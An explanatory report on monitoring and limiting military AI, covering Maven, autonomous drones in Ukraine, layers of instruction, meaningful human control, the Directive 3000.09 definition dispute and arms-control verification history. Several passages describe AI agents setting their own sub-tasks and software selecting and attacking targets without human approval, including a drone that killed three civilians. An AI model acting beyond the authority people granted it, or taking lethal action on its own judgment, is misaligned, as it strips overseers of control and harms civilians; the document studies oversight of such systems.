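# Monitoring and Controlling Military AI Development: What Limits on a Machine's Instructions Would Involve

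## What is being monitored, and who tells a military machine what to do

Military-relevant AI is artificial intelligence built for, adapted to or used in weapons, targeting, command, intelligence or military cyber operations. It includes civilian models used in those roles, and examples range from a chip that steers a drone to a chatbot that summarises reports on a classified network. Governments, researchers and companies have proposed continuing oversight of such systems, and some proposals would limit what people may instruct them to do. An instruction here is anything that people or another program use to set a system's task: the goal of its training, its standing rules, the settings for a mission or a typed request. Monitoring is difficult in large part because different people, often in different organisations, write these instructions.

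### Where AI enters military work

Armed forces use AI to sort satellite and drone images, to draw up and rank lists of possible targets, to steer vehicles when radio links or satellite navigation fail, to compare plans of attack, and to find or exploit weaknesses in computer networks. Few of these tasks involve a weapon that attacks unaided. Some do not need military software. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre point out that large general-purpose models have capabilities that could help someone launch a cyber attack. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 publicly documented systems from nine countries, including command software, robotic ground vehicles, unmanned submarines and loitering munitions, which are drones that search for a target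 and crash into it.

The fullest public account of AI targeting concerns the Maven Smart System, a platform that Palantir supplies to the US Department of Defense. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how it works. The platform gathers feeds from drones, satellites, radar and signals intelligence; one regional command drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts check the labels. A user can then pick a target, compare the weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result, all in one interface. Large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, answer analysts' questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

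Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran. That figure measures pace but not how many of the identifications were right, and it comes from an official with a programme to promote. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Newsmax, reports Palantir's position that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

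In navigation and guidance, by contrast, the software acts after the person has finished. Many Ukrainian drones have a function called target lock. The operator marks a target for the drone's camera, and the guidance software keeps steering towards it if Russian jamming cuts the drone's link to the operator. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, adds that some drones find their own route by matching camera images to stored satellite maps. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* describes a case from November 2025 in which a Ukrainian drone lost its link and still struck the Russian tank that a human had selected.

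An autonomous weapon system goes further, selecting and attacking targets without human action once someone has activated it. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian report based on the New York Times. Ukrainian investigators concluded from the wreckage that AI had selected the final target, though they represent one party to the war. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* gives their reasoning: the recovered drones carried small Nvidia computers and lacked communication antennas, and the most likely target was a set of propane tanks of a sort the system had learned to recognise.

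Accounts that agree on the facts of the strike still label it differently. International Business Times describes a system operating entirely on its own, while McAuliffe calls it "partial autonomy" because people picked the general area. The strike still fits the definition above. The Turkish outlet Anews explains that such weapons act on sensor data and predefined target characteristics, so the person who launches one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

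### From data to updates

Developing a military AI system starts with data. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) cites a DefenseScoop report that Enabled Intelligence, a start-up in Virginia, has added more than 500,000 hours of labelled combat-drone footage from Ukraine to its library for training military models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs on such data come close to the labels. Inference is running the finished model on a new input, such as a frame from a drone's camera.

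Training and inference need very different amounts of compute, the processing work that AI chips do. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute used to train the leading models grew ten billionfold between 2010 and 2022, whereas a single task for a finished model generally takes far less. They conclude that control over chips works best at the training stage. Afterwards, people can copy, leak or steal the model, and adapt it with a little further training. However, they compare one training run with one task, and a system with many users runs a great many tasks. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to figures that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, gave at the conference Harper covered. Mazol called compute one of the department's biggest challenges. He said the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial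 data centres and also wants containerised computing close to the troops. Training and inference may therefore happen in different places, so a monitor who watches only one can miss the other.

Developers test a model after training it, but the results hold only for conditions like those of the test. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe brittleness, a rapid loss of performance when a model meets something outside its training data, including changes that a person would think irrelevant. In one of their scenarios, a targeting model trained on forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In another, developers train a system on many landscapes but test and tune it only in temperate Europe, and the tuning worsens its performance elsewhere. These scenarios illustrate a known weakness and are not measurements of a fielded weapon.

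In the next stage, integration, engineers connect the model to sensors, databases, weapons and other software. Deployment follows, and users start to change how the model works. Stanley said his office pushes out Maven's algorithms and the operational community then takes the process and reconstructs it. Users also find new purposes for the platform, which now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, as Edwards reports in *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

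Suppose an authority had examined and approved Maven at the start of 2026, when its language model was Anthropic's Claude. After a contract dispute, the Pentagon ordered its vendors to remove Claude from their defence work, and other suppliers agreed to provide models for classified networks. CSIS could not establish which of those models, if any, would go into Maven. Testing the platform with Claude would reveal little about how it performs with a replacement, although the name, the screens and most of the users would stay the same. Performance can also drift when the code has not changed, because the enemy, the terrain or the season has. These problems explain the interest in continuous monitoring, which means checking a system throughout development, deployment and updates instead of approving or inspecting it once.

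### The layers of instruction

The operator's order is one of several layers of instruction in a system like Maven or in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia. Most of the other layers are in place before the operator arrives.

| Layer | What it settles | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | What the model learns to recognise or produce | The model's developer, sometimes a government agency |
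| Supplier's standing rules | Which uses the supplier excludes | The company that supplies the model |
| Integrator's settings | Data feeds, choice of model, available tools, permissions | The firm that assembles the platform, and in part its users |
| Mission limits and target descriptions | Area, time, no-strike zones, kinds of object to attack | Commanders, mission planners and weapon programmers |
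| Operator's request | The task of the moment | An analyst, pilot or gunner |
| Sub-tasks | The steps towards fulfilling the request | An AI agent, within the permissions that people gave it |

The training objective is hard to see from outside and hard for a user to change. Developers of self-targeting drones typically train the vision model on thousands of images in broad categories such as "military truck" or "person", and the weapon can later search only for what those categories contain. According to the Ukrainian account, nobody told the drone used on 6 July to attack propane tanks that day. Operators gave it a location, and its training and target description determined what it attacked there. A rule about operators' orders would therefore have covered only the location.

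Suppliers write standing rules into a usage policy that defines what customers may do with a model. They can also train the model to refuse some requests. Anthropic's terms excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and its dispute with the Pentagon was over these exclusions. A contract term binds the customer but does not by itself stop a program from running.

The integrator's layer is less distinct than the table suggests. Palantir connects the feeds and provides access to the language models. It also offers Maven Logic, a tool for building and releasing new functions without writing code. Anyone allowed to use it can do part of the integrator's work. Mission limits can appear on the same screen. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes blue outlines that mark friendly forces and no-strike zones.

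AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps and use other software to do it, add instructions that no person wrote. If an analyst asks for every vehicle near a certain road that might carry missiles, an agent could break this into a search of last night's detections, a filter by size, a check against intercepted signals and a ranking by distance. The analyst sees the ranking, but whether a long civilian lorry stays on it depends on the filter, which the agent wrote, and on the categories, which a developer chose perhaps years earlier. Palantir has published demonstrations in which agents query detections from drones and recommend next steps. It is not public how much of this Maven's agents do in real operations, or how closely people check the intermediate steps. CSIS notes that neither the government nor its partners have stated whether AI agents write any of Maven's own code.

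So a proposal to limit instructions has to specify which layer of instructions it covers. A ban on asking for certain targets does little if someone can add the same targets to a description file, and a supplier's prohibition no longer applies once the integrator changes supplier.

### Limits on development, limits on use, and a responsible person

Proposals for controlling military AI often fail to distinguish three aims that need different kinds of monitoring. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mentions design standards, bans on whole applications such as lethal autonomous weapons, and limits on the types of decision AI may make.

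Limits on development try to prevent a capability from existing. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does this for a technology, and the ban on anti-personnel mines does it for a weapon without restricting the underlying chemistry. For AI, monitors would have to watch data, chips and training. Lamberth and Scharre think an attempt to contain the technology as a whole is unlikely to succeed, because AI is dual use (it has both civilian and military uses) and already widespread. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma for governments, which want to curb costly competition in a military technology without giving up its civilian value.

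Limits on use allow the capability to exist but restrict what people do with it, so a monitor would examine deployed systems, mission settings and records of operations. Lamberth and Scharre find that in wartime, states have generally kept complete bans better than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. They also judge a total prohibition on military AI unworkable, so most realistic rules for AI will be the kind that states have kept less well.

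A government may instead want somebody to be accountable for each use of force, however capable the software is. This is largely the aim of the US directive on autonomous weapons and of proposals for "meaningful human control", a phrase whose meaning is disputed. Evidence of compliance would then have to show who approved a strike, what they knew and whether they could have stopped it. A force might follow such a rule while using very capable software, or break it while using a simple program if tired staff approve the program's output without reading it.

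Jamming is the main practical argument for autonomy in Ukraine, because a rule that required a live link until impact would disable a drone the moment the enemy jammed it. Ukraine also hopes that autonomy will let a smaller army run more drones per operator. But the law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, and the International Committee of the Red Cross warns that weapons with hard-to-predict effects make this difficult. A rule could address much of both concerns by allowing software to finish an attack on a target that a person chose while forbidding it to choose the target. However, a drone that the rule allows and one that it forbids may have the same body, camera and chip, and differ only in their code.

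### Verification and the transparency-security trade-off

Verification is how one party checks another's claim that it is keeping a rule, and it is not usually expected to detect every violation. Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense quoted in *AI Verification*, asked that a state be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. For missiles, "in time" could mean months. Software allows less time because, as Lamberth and Scharre observe, a state could update its systems after the inspectors leave, far faster than it could build another missile. The outside of a weapon also reveals little, so many experts have argued that an inspector would need full access to a system's software. *AI Verification* treats this view as the root of many of the difficulties.

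Full access is what states are least willing to give. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain the reluctance with a model of two states. State B might arm in secret, and state A wants assurance that it will not. If B admits no inspectors, an agreement can hold only when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. A period of secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ, G is how much more B gets from being newly armed than it gets if the agreement collapses, and δ discounts the future. The left-hand side is what B risks by cheating. S is the value the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most A can offer B for complying. B loses it if the arming succeeds, because the new weapons become known, or if the arming fails but A detects the attempt, which happens with probability τ.

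When τ is small, a side can give in to the temptation, and inspection raises τ. But inspection may also change what each side could expect from a conflict. Inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no prohibited weapons may learn how to attack the base. If A would learn enough to do better by breaking the agreement and exploiting the knowledge, B will foresee this and refuse access. Because of this transparency-security trade-off, no agreement is viable if no level of access is both revealing enough for A and safe enough for B, even though both would gain from an agreement. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq, though it had nothing to hide, obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it believed that the United States would exploit the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

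The Zaporizhzhia wreckage shows how the trade-off might look for AI. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the object-recognition software was unencrypted and the code readable. That would be close to ideal for a treaty inspector, who could read the target description, but for Russia it was a leak. An opponent who knows what a weapon looks for can try to hide those objects or build decoys.

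Continuous monitoring would deal with the update problem but increase exposure. Lamberth and Scharre describe devices on military systems that would alert inspectors to any change in software. They warn that a force that improves its software on the eve of a conflict could trigger an alert, and other states might mistake the change for a violation. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never reports cheating that did not happen. That assumption looks doubtful for software that changes often and for many legitimate reasons, and the trade-off may be harsher for military AI than for the weapons they studied.

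## Conceptual analysis: what counts as controlling an instructed task

People who draft a limit on instructions have to choose which layer it covers and what it restricts: the wording of a request, its purpose, the function the software performs, the type of target, the resulting behaviour, or the role that a person keeps. Inspectors need different evidence for each option, and every option permits or prohibits some cases that the drafters did not intend it to.

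A traffic office, a reconnaissance unit and a team preparing a strike could all enter the request "find vehicles of this type in this area", where the vehicle is a long, heavy lorry that hauls cement in peacetime and can carry missiles in war. One image-recognition model could serve all three and return the same list of positions.

| What a rule might name | Traffic office | Reconnaissance unit | Strike team |
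|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Find vehicles of this type in this area" | The same | The same |
| Purpose | Decide which road to strengthen | Learn where the enemy has moved | Choose what to hit |
| Function | Detect and count | Detect, locate and track | Detect, locate, rank and pass to a weapon |
| Type of target | None | None yet | Lorries that may carry missiles |
| Resulting behaviour | A list | A list | A list, then an attack |
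| Person's role | An engineer reads the total | An analyst checks the images | An officer approves each attack, or nobody does |

### Wording and purpose

Wording is the easiest of these to inspect, since an inspector needs only complete and unaltered logs of what people typed and of the system's standing rules. But a filter for words such as "strike" and "target" would pass the strike team's request, which contains neither, and stop a road engineer who asks for the best targets for resurfacing. A good classifier would let the engineer's request through, but it could not catch the strike team's from the sentence alone, because the user has left out what the request is for.

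In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, gives the related example of an intelligence analyst who is ordered to list ten priority targets in an area. She asks an AI platform for them, much as someone might ask for restaurants in a city. She controls her request, but DiNapoli argues that her control over the result is an illusion if the platform's developers do not understand how it produces the list. A limit on the wording of instructions would cover her request but not how the platform ranks the targets.

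Purpose separates the three users much better, but the evidence for it lies outside the software. An inspector would need the unit's orders and a record of what it did with the list. Those documents would reveal military plans, and on Coe and Vaynman's account, states have most reason to refuse that kind of access. Purposes also change. A reconnaissance unit may log lorries for a week with no attack in mind, and another unit may then use the log to plan one. A ban on searches that serve a strike would miss this unless it also covered stored data. The ban would also forbid a commander from searching for buses and ambulances before an attack in order to spare them, although the law of war requires feasible precautions of this sort.

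### Function and type of target

The United States defines autonomous weapon systems by function. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, they are systems that can select and engage targets unaided. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they need no further input to attack, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. To apply such a rule, an inspector has to see how the system's parts connect, and in particular whether a detection can trigger a weapon without anyone's approval.

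The test gives a clear answer for a drone that finds a lorry and dives on it, but Smith (2016), in *Controlling Humans and Machines*, shows how easily the answer can become unclear. A commander might order a weapon to attack lorries of a certain type in an area. She might instead order it to attack everything in the area, with software that holds fire unless the object is a lorry of that type. Under the first description the machine starts attacks, and under the second it restrains an attack that a human started, but the same lorries are destroyed. Smith's own examples include a submunition, one of the small bombs that a cluster weapon scatters, which would go off only if a vehicle with certain characteristics passed. Another is the Israeli Harpy, which searches a wide area for enemy radars and dives into them, and which fits either description. A ban on machines that select targets could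 therefore forbid the selective submunition but allow an older kind that may explode on anyone.

The same ban would permit software that does everything except fire. DiNapoli cites press reports on Habsora, or "the Gospel", an Israeli platform that recommended bombing sites in Gaza to human analysts. According to one report, AI helped the Israeli military assemble new targets faster than it could attack them.

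To check a rule on target types, an inspector would examine the description file and the categories the model learned in training. These mostly record what an object looks like, but its legal status depends largely on what people are doing with it. A rule that allowed attacks on missile carriers and forbade attacks on cement lorries would protect a cement lorry with a launcher under its tarpaulin and allow an attack on a retired missile carrier that now hauls cement.

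An attack can also go wrong when the description of the target is sound. In DiNapoli's example, a commander sends a drone to attack a man aged thirty to forty in a blue hat within a small map square, and the drone kills a civilian. If several men there fitted the description, it was too broad, and responsibility lies mainly with the commander and the intelligence staff. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, responsibility may lie with the people who designed and tested it, and an inspector reading the description would find no fault in it.

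Groups of targets raise a further difficulty because their members can separate after they are selected. The Pentagon offers "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm after such a formation twenty minutes after aircraft spotted it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and the directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt them one by one. The question is harder still with lorries, which can mix with others of the same type. An officer may select six in a car park at noon, and by twenty past they may be on a motorway among dozens of the same model that the officer did not select.

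### Behaviour, and Schieman's three obstacles

A rule might disregard the instruction and judge only what the system does. The inspector would then want test results, strike records and evidence from the ground. Until an attack happens, this evidence cannot distinguish the traffic office from the strike team, because both have a list. Outcomes can also be misleading. A weapon that would attack any lorry does nothing wrong on a day when every lorry in the area carries missiles. A careful crew may hit a civilian because the enemy swapped vehicles a minute earlier, and they would then break the rule even though their instruction was sound when they gave it.

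In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024) of the US Military Academy explains why lawful behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems. He is responding to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued that robotic weapons might follow the law of war more consistently than soldiers do because they would feel no anger or fear. Schieman accepts that soldiers often break the law but observes that, with rare exceptions, they can understand what it requires. He describes three obstacles that a machine would have to overcome to understand the law as well.

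Rules vary in how specific they are. Some prescribe an exact act in exact circumstances, as a line of computer code does. Others, such as "treat people with respect", are general and cover many cases without listing any. Rules also vary in whether they require, permit or prohibit an act. The law of war contains rules of many kinds, and a machine that handles one kind well may fail with another.

Another obstacle is that the meaning of the words shifts. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "all reasonable precautions" against civilian losses in sea and air operations. This can be a strict rule or almost no rule, depending on how demandingly "reasonable" is read. The right reading depends on how a community uses the word, and communities may differ.

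Schieman calls the remaining obstacle global reasoning, which means weighing many rules together against the whole situation. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry the red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles, even ones that seemed to be giving medical care. Such vehicles were also used to recover weapons and intelligence after a fight. A machine that found an unmarked lorry of a type those rules covered loading wounded men would need to reconcile the treaty with the rules of engagement. To do so, it would need to know the reasons for both and how people had resolved similar cases.

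Schieman has some sympathy with the objection that commanders need only machines that act as the law requires, whether or not the machines follow rules in any deeper sense. But he replies that a machine trained on examples of lawful attacks learns a pattern that resembles the law. It might learn that it should usually avoid attacking civilians, when the law forbids such attacks without exception, and its developers could not detect the difference by examining the model's internals. Such patterns are also brittle. This reply applies better to a drone's vision model than to a current language model, which can quote the Protocol and apply it to a described case. However, a system's ability to state a rule does not establish that the rule governs what the system does. Schieman does not claim that the obstacles are permanent.

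His argument gives people drafting limits a class of instructions to name, those that leave a legal judgment to the machine. "Attack lorries of this type unless civilian losses would be unreasonable" belongs to this class because the machine must decide whether the losses would be unreasonable, which is the hardest judgment in the operation. "List lorries of this type in this square" requires no legal judgment.

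### The role left to a person

A rule may instead require people to do certain things before anyone uses force. To check compliance, an inspector would look at who approved an attack, what their screen showed, how long they had to decide and what training they had. Counting approvals would not be enough, because a person can fire a weapon without meaningfully controlling it. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, give the example of a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. An officer who approves attacks on forty lorries in ten minutes may have little more control.

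Screens matter because they can cause errors that people later blame on the users. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker near Singapore and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew, but DiNapoli notes that federal accident investigators found the design of the touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

A strict rule on the human role would forbid some weapons that have attracted little objection. Horowitz and Scharre count at least 30 countries with defensive systems that shoot down incoming rockets, missiles or aircraft under human supervision, without a person approving each shot, because the attack may be over before a person could respond. Smith adds the case of software that could prevent a weapon from hitting a hospital marked on its map even when the operator wants to fire. A principle that put human authority first would count against such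 software.

The best-known attempt to say what the person must contribute is "meaningful human control", a phrase that the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats at United Nations talks in Geneva, derive it from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and a person who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, without understanding the situation, does not supply control in any real sense. They propose four elements:

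- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context;
- timely human action, with the potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

Horowitz and Scharre identify three components of meaningful human control. The first is that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. The second is that they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. The third is that designers and testers have made the weapon controllable and its operators are trained to control it.

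The two accounts differ most over intervention. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, demanded full awareness of the target area and a means of aborting an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre object that a thrown rock can't be recalled either, so the standard would outlaw weapons as old as the sling without identifying what is new about autonomy. Roff and Moyes still include intervention but define it more loosely. They allow it to come from another system or process, and "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. This answers much of the objection, but it also means that an automatic cut-out could satisfy a requirement that seems to call for a person.

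Roff and Moyes are stricter about scale. They want the people fighting to control each attack, so a general's standing order would not count, and no weapon could start another attack without a person's order. But the law does not fix the size of an attack. Six lorries in a car park can plausibly be one. Roff and Moyes fear that, with autonomous weapons, the term will come to cover much more, for example every lorry of a given type in a province over two days, and that the commander will then know little about the places where force would be used. An inspector checking this standard would need limits in kilometres and hours as well as a signature approving the attack.

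The United States has declined to adopt the phrase. Its directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment varies with the environment in which a weapon operates.

Critics find both phrases too vague to apply. Horowitz and Scharre, who support the idea of meaningful human control, warn that without a definition it becomes an "empty platitude". Smith points out that "control" can mean checking something or commandeering it, and that a formal definition will not remove the other meanings. The American phrase has confused senior officers. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, told reporters that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision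 cycle to authorise an attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong".

Defenders of the standard answer that it has to be loose because it covers very different weapons. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and a soldier entering a room may have a fraction of a second to decide, so no fixed amount of information or time would suit both. DiNapoli adds that the law of war already uses terms such as "feasible precautions" and "superfluous injury", and that civil courts work with the "reasonable person". He proposes that control is generally meaningful if a human can still understand and shape a system's outcomes. People can exercise this control by designing and testing the system, operating it or overseeing it, and if they have less control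 in one of these ways, they need more in the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross doubts that control at the earlier stages can make up for little or none when the weapon selects and attacks targets.

The comparison with civil courts shows a limit of this defence. Judges have established what the reasonable person standard requires through many published decisions, while most targeting decisions stay secret. Even if a commander can work with a flexible standard, an inspector has to know what would count as a breach.

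### Divided tasks and tasks that software sets for itself

Preparing a strike can involve many separate requests to a program. A team might ask it to find lorries of a certain type, remove those on a civil registration list, sort the rest by distance, convert their positions into coordinates and identify which weapons are in range. A haulage company could have an innocent reason for every request except the last, and the team could send that one to a different program.

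The US Army has already tested equipment that divides the work in this way. At its Project Convergence exercise in 2020, a ground station called TITAN gathered and enriched data, software called Prometheus used the data to recognise threats and generate coordinates, and a third tool, FIRESTORM, matched the targets with weapons. According to DiNapoli, Michael Meier, a senior legal adviser to the Army, observed that none of the three is a weapon system, so Directive 3000.09 does not govern them. Many tools for developing targets also fall outside states' legal reviews of new weapons.

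To catch a divided task, an inspector would have to trace the list from the program that made it to whoever or whatever uses it next, which could require records from several suppliers and networks. Drafters could avoid the tracing by forbidding every step that might lead to a strike, but that would also forbid the traffic office's request.

Requests are harder to attribute when software sets its own tasks. A commander might tell an AI agent to keep a bridge open. The agent could infer that heavy lorries threaten the bridge, because of their weight or the missiles they may carry, and send an image model a request that no person typed, "find vehicles of this type in this area". Keeping the bridge open could involve traffic planning or a strike, and the agent could move from one to the other as it learned more. A rule on wording would have to cover messages between programs, and a rule on purpose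 would have to specify whether a sub-task inherits the purpose of the original order.

Roff and Moyes anticipated part of this problem. Their transparency element requires that operators can understand a system's goals, subgoals and constraints, and can question it about its reasoning when necessary. This is feasible for ten subgoals, but if an agent writes thousands in an hour, the person reviewing them is approving them without understanding them, like someone who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on.

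NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, reports that the Pentagon revised a targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Humans currently initiate actions, but the doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true if starting a search does not count as a critical operational decision.

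### The 2026 dispute over definitions

On 5 June 2026 the White House issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. Analysts disagreed over how far the update should go. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition is already based on function, but that people still apply it to the drone or missile. By their figures, drones now fly about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Software such as Ukraine's Delta combines the sensor feeds and tracks where each drone is and whose it is. They argue that as such software begins to choose targets too, the lethal decision moves into the software. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits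 inside a munition or runs as software that commands one.

They also describe the intended scope more loosely, as any agent inside the military whose actions can lead to killing or destruction. In the vehicle search, the formal definition leaves the strike team's software outside the directive for as long as an officer must approve each attack. The looser description covers that software, and probably the reconnaissance unit's too. Bondar and Mande want the United States to build this software and experiment with autonomy sooner, with systematic evaluation alongside, and CSIS does not propose the change as a way to slow that work.

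Just Security favours a narrower update that keeps the existing categories and clarifies them. It mainly argues that a weapon's technical capacity does not determine its category. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack, which would make them semi-autonomous in use. The article asks the Pentagon to state how tightly bounded a target group must be and which category covers AI agents that plan and carry out several steps. It concedes that autonomy may in future lie less in individual weapons than in networks of connected platforms.

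The two sides agree about where the technology is going but differ over what the directive's testing and review procedure should cover. The CSIS proposal would extend the directive to the software that links sensors to weapons, where the parts of a divided task are combined, but this could also cover a great deal of ordinary data handling. The narrower approach focuses on the weapon and how a military unit uses it. The weapon's classification can then change with an order or a software setting, which a single inspection would miss. Horowitz returned to the question with Lauren Kahn in October 2026 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, arguing that lawmakers need to know how autonomous a weapon is, not just whether it is autonomous. A graded scale would suit the Altius better than a yes or a no, although each grade would add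 another boundary to argue over.

A new definition in the directive would still apply only within the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in using armed drones. If the agency searched for vehicles of this type in this area as the first step of its own strike, neither the current definition nor the CSIS version would apply.

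## The historical record: what inspection has achieved with other weapons

Inspectors have checked nuclear weapons programmes for more than fifty years, and researchers have studied that record and older attempts at arms control for guidance on AI. The record is better than sceptics might expect, but nearly all of the successes involved objects that inspectors could count. Results were worse where the banned item was easy to hide.

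### Comparing the agreements

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) makes the widest comparison of past attempts to restrict weapons. Its summary table has 44 entries, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Some entries cover several agreements, including one that groups five on American and Soviet or Russian nuclear arsenals. The table records each attempt's legal form, type of restriction, motive and outcome. The report counts an attempt as a success if states held back from developing, building, deploying or using the weapon, even if only for a period or with some violators. Six entries failed, including the papal ban on crossbows and the 1907 rule against bombing undefended cities. The results of three are unknown, and most of the rest held at least for a time.

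They then sorted the traits associated with success into two groups, desirability and feasibility. A limit is desirable to states if a weapon's horrors or dangers outweigh its military value, and military value usually matters most. It is feasible if the line is clear, armed forces can keep to it, states can see whether others comply, and few states have to agree. Legal form made little difference. Formal inspection was not essential either. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no verification clause, perhaps because rivals could watch one another build battleships.

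States mostly held back because they feared retaliation in kind, which made restraint fragile. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and both sides stopped sparing cities. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars by James Morrow, who found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. These qualitative judgments about very different cases cannot show how much each trait contributed.

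Miars, Riley and colleagues tried to measure verification in *Trust but Quantify*, using an index that came out of a two-day research sprint at Uppsala University in April 2026. The index scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables. It gives the most weight to the number of checking mechanisms and the depth of access, then to whether inspections start automatically and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover. It gives the least weight to the inspectors' independence and to provisions for satellites and other remote sensing.

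Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more on average than agreements on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82. The Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly observation aircraft over one another's territory, scored 36.47, above the average for high-risk weapons. START I, the 1991 American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at 58.69. Miars and colleagues attribute this pattern to politics, since two rivals of similar strength had equal reason and equal power to insist on strict checks.

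The index uses weights that its authors chose, though readers can change them with an interactive tool. A larger problem is that the index measures a treaty's written provisions, which are a poor guide to whether states comply. The Antarctic Treaty scored 17.35, yet Scharre and Lamberth count its ban on weapons in Antarctica as a success, because weapons there would have had little military value. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty scored 53.74 and collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile.

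### Nuclear safeguards and the sites nobody declared

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares what inspectors caught and missed under agreements that stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, agreements that limit American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely used system has had no known major failure, while weaker predecessors missed serious violations. Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor with OpenAI's policy team, acknowledges that this record would not include violations that stayed secret. The strongest systems have also faced few known attempts to cheat.

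Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments declare how much uranium and plutonium they have and where, and IAEA inspectors visit the declared sites to weigh, sample and count the material. Seals and cameras cover material that nobody should be moving. Inspectors measure many containers roughly to catch someone taking a lot from a few, and measure a random sample precisely to catch someone taking a little from many.

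The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", its estimate of the material needed for one bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, though critics consider the agency's estimates too high. For the most sensitive material, it aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection. It inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, to discover a loss before anyone could finish a weapon.

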